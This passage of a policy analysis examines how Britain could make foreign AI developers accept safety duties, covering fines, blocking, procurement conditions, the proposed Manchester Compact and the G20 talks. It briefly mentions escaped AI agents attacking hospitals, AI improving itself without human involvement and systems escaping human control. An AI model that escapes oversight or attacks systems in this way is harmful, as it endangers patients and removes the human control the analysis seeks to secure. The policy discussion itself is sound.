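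Lord Clement-Jones tried again in the Lords, calling the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing a system elsewhere, according to Mondaq (2026).

The government is right that an order to shut down a British data centre would not stop an agent running in Virginia, and the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents belonged to an American company. But a dangerous system could also run in Britain, so there is still a case for a domestic power. The bill as introduced covers part of that case by letting ministers direct regulated bodies to act against a threat to national security, for instance by isolating a high-risk system. Such a direction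 could also protect a hospital from a foreign agent by cutting the hospital's connection, which shutting down a British data centre could not do.

### American measures against foreign enforcement

American courts refuse to enforce foreign fines, which helps American companies resist British regulators. In 2010, Congress went further and barred them from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of US free speech standards.

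In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries that impose what he called unfair fines on American companies, and told officials to look into British and European rules that affect free speech. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship, including Imran Ahmed, the British head of the group whose chatbot tests Baroness Kidron later cited.

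The most awkward measure for companies is probably a warning that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave more than a dozen technology companies in August 2025. He told them they could break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their security to satisfy a foreign government, and he named the Online Safety Act. A company that changed its service worldwide to satisfy Ofcom could therefore face trouble at home, but it would run much less risk if it made the change only for British users.

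In 2026, legislators in the US state of Wyoming considered a bill, the GRANITE Act, that would let people there sue foreign governments for trying to censor them. Federal law normally protects foreign states from lawsuits, so the Act might not survive a challenge.

These measures mostly concern speech. A British duty to test a model's hacking ability or report an escaped agent does not censor Americans or make them less secure. Drafters can lower the risk of a clash by keeping safety duties separate from content rules and by confining any product changes to the British version.

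### Fines, blocking and conditions on customers

A company that Britain can't force to pay a fine may still fear losing British customers. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year, $20 million of it in Britain, and would spend $5 million a year to comply. A fine of 10% of revenue would be $50 million, but the developer could ignore it if Britain couldn't collect it. Losing $20 million in sales would still be worse than spending $5 million, so the developer would do better to comply. If it earned only $2 million in Britain, it would do better to leave. If it earned nothing there, as may be true of a site like 4chan, it could ignore both threats.

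| Lever | What Britain needs | Record | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Assets in Britain, or a company willing to pay | 4chan refused; Clearview's appeal was unfinished in October 2025 | The company, if it pays |
| Blocking | Internet providers, app stores or payment firms that obey British courts | Civitai left without an order | British users, some of whom will use a VPN |
| Conditions on customers | British customers the company wants to keep | Used against Huawei | British customers, who may have to switch supplier |

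None of these British cases shows a fine working against a company without assets in Britain. The best evidence that restricting a service can work comes from South Korea. In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had almost no presence in the country, suspended new downloads of its chatbot there after the privacy regulator intervened. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, in late April, after DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy for Korean users. But DeepSeek wanted Korean users, and a company that doesn't want British users would have no reason to change.

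Blocking may become more common. A private member's bill from the Conservative MP Damian Hinds would require bots that collect material from British websites to identify their operators, and would let courts order internet providers to block persistent offenders, according to Press Gazette's *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*. New York's legislature has passed a similar bill. If both became law, an American bot operator would face a similar duty at home, and British website owners would depend less on blocking.

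Ministers have restricted a foreign technology supplier before by placing conditions on its UK customers. In October 2022 they ordered 35 telecoms operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The orders bound the operators, so ministers didn't need Huawei's agreement or a Chinese court.

The Cyber Bill could extend that approach. Lord Holmes, quoted by Mondaq, said the government's amendments would create a regime for high-risk suppliers and a scheme that could require companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance. Regulators can also put pressure on whoever launches a product in Britain. In the ICO statement *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) warned that the regulator would act against organisations that rush AI agents to market without proper privacy controls.

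Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Such a condition would be hard to enforce on every developer, because some models can be downloaded for free. It would be easier to begin with hospitals, banks and government departments, which already have regulators and sign contracts.

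Such a contract could require the developer to report incidents to the customer and the NCSC, give notice before it changes the model, and supply the safety documents it already files in the EU or California. The customer could withhold part of its fee until it received the documents, without going to a foreign court. This would work even if the developer had no British assets, as long as it wanted the contract, but it would not help when an agent breaks into a hospital and the agent's developer has never sold anything in Britain.

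## Seeking an international agreement on AI safeguards

A contract cannot bind a developer that has never sold anything in Britain, so Britain has a strong reason to want that developer's own government to impose similar safety duties. Burnham hopes to win other governments' agreement through the G20, whose members are 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Britain holds the presidency in 2027 and will host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

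### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Burnham described his proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, to the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. He read out parts of a letter in which AISI said it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports. AISI also warned in the letter that AI systems might start improving themselves without human involvement before any signs of it appeared, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

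The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

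These are aims rather than draft clauses, and people already interpret them differently. LBC describes the first guardrail as letting users tell the AI when it has gone wrong, which a complaints button would satisfy. The official wording calls for monitoring and some way to stop the system.

Human control is also the hardest of the four to promise. AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A government that guaranteed control of such systems would be promising something nobody yet knows how to deliver. Promises about incident reports and outside checks are easier to keep, because officials can see whether a report arrived or an evaluator was given access.

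In September, Burnham's first speech to the UN General Assembly had called for global standards that included access to powerful models as well as transparency (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). The four guardrails do not mention access. Independent experts cannot check much without it, so British negotiators should put it back.

### AISI's proposed standards

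AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that the details were still expected when Burnham spoke. Delegations will have a few weeks at most to study them. The US, as host, has no obligation to give the standards much time on the agenda.

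A text from AISI would become an international standard only if a body such as ETSI or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it. AISI can't give its own text that status, and the G20 doesn't write technical standards. Adoption could give the text some effect even if the G20 agreed on nothing, because the EU Code and California's law both refer to international standards.

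Countries would find it easiest to agree on what evaluators must record about each test, since AISI and its partners in the network of institutes have already agreed some guidance on that. A standard for how much risk is acceptable would take far longer. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but each company applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model meets it.

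### What earlier agreements required

Governments have made several AI agreements since 2023, but most had no enforceable requirements. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. They agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its developers had a particular responsibility to test it, but they set no tests, deadlines or penalties.

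In a separate, more practical statement on testing at Bletchley, leading developers and a smaller group of governments, not including China, agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. AISI has relied on that kind of cooperation ever since, but developers can still withdraw it, and they can also withdraw the promises they made in Seoul.

The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, after talks called the Hiroshima Process. It lists 11 actions, including testing models before release and publishing information about their limits. Companies can use the OECD's reporting scheme to describe what they have done, so outsiders can compare their claims. But companies face no penalty for filing a weak report or none at all.

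Political interest in the code also faded quickly. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) complain that leaders at the 2025 summit in Canada mostly left frontier models out of their discussions and issued a statement on AI and prosperity instead. The Manchester Compact could also lose political interest when the next G20 host has other priorities, unless a permanent body is responsible for collecting reports.

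Britain and the US refused to sign the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries signed it, including China. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics could now say that Burnham's guardrails also offer too little practical clarity on global governance.

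The only treaty in this group comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the US signed on the first day. To be bound, a country must also ratify the convention, which takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The organisation's treaty list shows whether Britain has ratified the convention and whether it is now in force.

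A country that ratifies the convention must ensure that its public bodies use AI in ways that respect human rights, and must report to the other members on how it does so. It has more freedom with private companies, because it can take "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's rules to them directly. It may also exempt activities that protect national security. So even if the UK ratified the convention, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to show AISI a model under it.

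| Agreement | What governments must do | What developers must do | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | No consequence |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Nothing binding; they plan to test models | Cooperate voluntarily | No consequence |
| G7 code, 2023 | Nothing binding; they promote the code | Take 11 voluntary actions and, if they wish, report to the OECD | Bad publicity at most |
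| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding duties after ratification | Only what national law requires | Questions from other members |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Nothing binding | Nothing | No consequence |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | No draft text yet | Openness, incident reports and outside checks, as aims | No draft text yet |

### Turning one guardrail into a duty

Either an EU-style test of the model or an Illinois-style compliance audit would satisfy the third guardrail as it stands. If the G20 adopted it word for word, a developer that did not want outsiders to examine its new model could hire an accounting firm to confirm that staff had followed the company's safety policy. The developer could then truthfully say that independent experts had checked its risk management. To prevent this, the text needs to define the check.

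Even with a proper definition, the developer could decline to hand over the model, or offer only the public version with every safeguard switched on. Evaluators therefore need a right of access. The developer could also choose a friendly evaluator without the relevant skills, so somebody has to decide who is qualified. After a good evaluation, the report may stay with one government, and another country will repeat the work unless the two have agreed what the report contains and who may read it. The duty also needs consequences for developers that refuse to take part, because without them it is voluntary in practice.

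No government in the table below has all five elements.

| Element | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the check | No; AISI agrees its tests with developers | Yes, in the Code | Partly; Illinois defines a compliance audit from 2028 |
| Right of access | No | Yes; the AI Office can demand access | Partly; Illinois auditors must see what they need, but there is no federal right |
| Qualified evaluators | Partly; AISI has them, but private firms lack a recognised certificate | Partly; the company first decides who is suitable | Partly; Illinois sets conditions but licenses nobody |
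| Shared reporting | Partly; AISI publishes some results | Partly; the AI Office needs a confidentiality arrangement to share secrets abroad | Partly; Illinois developers publish a redacted audit |
| Consequence for refusal | None | Fines, or restrictions on the model | Fines in Illinois; nothing federal |

The EU comes closest. In Britain, the regulator that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants would supply the missing right of access.

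Officials at the G20 could agree on a definition and a report format without changing any law, but they could not create a right of access or a fine that way. In Britain, a treaty gives the government no new power over a company until Parliament passes legislation, and the G20 does not make treaties. Burnham's compact would therefore need a British bill to take full effect, and the argument in Westminster is mostly about when to introduce it.

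### Whether a bill should wait

Burnham told the UN that governments had responded to the 2008 financial crisis by agreeing on common principles through the G20 and then applying them at home. He said AI now needed the same approach.

There is a good argument for this order, because a British statute would be hard to enforce against a developer without British assets. If Britain wrote its own definition of a safety evaluation in 2027 and the G20 chose another that November, companies would have to prepare for both and Parliament might have to amend a new law. An escaped agent can also attack a British hospital from a country that has no safety law. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson making the general point that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone".

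Narayan has given a weaker reason for not introducing a bill. At Labour's 2026 conference, he said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (AI more capable than any human), because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

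John Buyers, an AI lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks being sued by the work's owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The leading British case hardly tested this, because the photograph agency Getty Images, which sued the developer Stability AI, dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. Even an actual ban on training models in Britain would not affect the American and Chinese models that British people use.

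The case for legislating first comes mainly from two parliamentary committees. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September, and its chair, Alex Sobel, said the protections could not wait. The committee found that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). It proposed stricter duties for riskier systems and lighter ones for the rest. Its list of possible prohibitions includes manipulative "subliminal techniques" and the development of very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*).

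Not every regulator thought the law inadequate. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". This is useful evidence against rewriting data protection law, but it has little bearing on frontier testing, which is not the ICO's job.

The best argument for a bill is that legislation takes a long time. Burnham said the world could not wait for the Manchester summit before acting. Ministers introduced the Cyber Bill in November 2025, and it was still before Parliament more than 12 months later. If they introduced an AI bill straight after the summit and it moved at the same pace, it would still be before Parliament in December 2028. Once it passed, companies would need time to prepare. AISI has warned that the signs of self-improvement may come late, which makes this timetable look risky.

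The comparison with 2008 supports the committees more than Burnham's account of it suggests. Britain legislated while international talks were under way. Ministers introduced what became the Banking Act 2009 in October 2008, a month before G20 leaders agreed their first common principles in Washington, and Parliament passed it the following February, before the G20 met in London that April. Unlike AISI, bank regulators also had statutory powers throughout, which they could use to start applying new principles.

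A bill would also help Britain's negotiators, who are asking other governments to make developers accept independent checks. Those governments can fairly ask why British law doesn't require these checks.

When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry into AI security risks, its chair, Liam Byrne, said that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's November report listed five approaches that depend on one another, including legislation and an international convention, and warned that each had limits on its own. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention in 2027.

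LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for a British bill and an international agreement to prohibit the pursuit of superintelligence. Darren Jones, a former Labour Cabinet Office minister, has asked for a treaty on developing superintelligence safely, and said he did not want a ban on innovation.

The committee's answer is the most convincing, provided the bill is narrow. The bill could let a regulator obtain a model, require incident reports and fine a developer that refuses. It could leave test methods and report formats to regulations, which ministers could adapt to whatever the G20 agrees. That would address Burnham's worry about doing the work twice. As with the Cyber Bill, ministers should publish draft regulations early.

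### What the US and China might accept

The G20 works by consensus. It has no treaty and takes no binding votes, so one determined member can usually weaken a text until little of substance remains.

The US is the most obvious obstacle. Koopman reports that hours before Burnham's speech to the UN, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said America would "encourage it, not rein it in". A week earlier he had called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

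Trump objects to outside control, but not to every safety measure. His government already reviews some models before release if their developers agree. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition against AI risks, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the US could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The US might therefore sign an agreement that praised voluntary testing and gave American officials a prominent role. It is much less likely to give foreign experts the right to examine American models. The agreement it could accept would add very little to what AISI has now.

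China has been more willing to sign general statements, including those from Bletchley and Paris. It has also proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation, so it may not want Britain to lead. The Chinese authorities receive the results of the country's own security assessments, and Beijing would probably resist letting foreign evaluators into Chinese companies. When The Economist asked whether Britain could bring the US and China together on supervising AI, Burnham said it "feels challenging" (Hornung, 2026, *Burnham*).

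The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, is more hopeful. Its July 2026 report found broad agreement among governments that four dangers need urgent attention: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape control. The Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules* describes two of the report's proposals. Extra safety measures would apply to AI systems trained with at least about 10^26 to 10^27 operations, and developers would report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

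Both proposals would fit some existing laws better than others. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is already subject to the strictest EU duties, since it is at five times the EU's threshold, but it would fall below the proposed international one. A 72-hour deadline would match New York's, be 12 days shorter than California's ordinary 15-day deadline, and be a day longer than the EU Code allows for the most serious disruption to infrastructure. The figures would work as minimum standards, which any country could make stricter. If the G20 agreed them as a common ceiling, the EU would have to weaken its rules. Governments would also have to agree on more than the dangers, because those that fear the same attack can still disagree about who may inspect whose models.

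Russia's negotiators could withhold their consent to an AI text in protest over matters unrelated to AI. Russia is a G20 member, but Burnham says British sanctions bar Vladimir Putin from attending the Manchester summit. European diplomats also refused to be photographed with the Russian foreign minister at a G20 event in Atlanta in October 2026.

In practice, one member cannot always block an agreement by withholding consensus. When the US boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, most of the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could likewise seek a compact without the US in Manchester, but this would leave out the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

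### A smaller agreement

The United Nations is working to the same deadline. At a summit it held with Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to set up, by 2027, a framework on AI risks with credible, independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he suggested countries could improve interoperability through comparable assessments and common terms, without all adopting the same model.

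Comparable assessments are a more realistic aim than Burnham's. He asked the UN for "a single set of global principles and standards". Such harmonisation would require governments with very different laws to agree on one text, while comparable assessments require them only to produce evidence that others can understand. Britain could offer the same definitions and report formats to the UN and the G20, which would at least stop them from producing rival versions.

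If the US and China will not agree to more than general principles, Britain could seek firmer commitments from other countries. BetaKit reports that policy advisers discussed a coalition of "middle powers" at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026. One adviser, describing the coalition's limits, said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the right chips.

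A coalition would have more buying power than Britain alone. Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea have about 735 million people between them, more than ten times Britain's population, so withholding a model from all of them would cost a developer much more. Without adopting identical laws, each could require hospitals, banks and government departments to buy only models that had passed an independent evaluation, and accept evaluations carried out for any of the others.

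Britain could attach such an arrangement to the compact as an annex. Every G20 member would sign the general principles, and willing countries would also sign the annex. The annex should name an authority in each country, define the evaluation report and set a deadline for passing on incident warnings. The US would not have to give way in Manchester and could join later. But it could also object to the annex from the start. British ministers would then have to decide whether to go ahead while AISI still needs American consent to see some of the models the annex covers.
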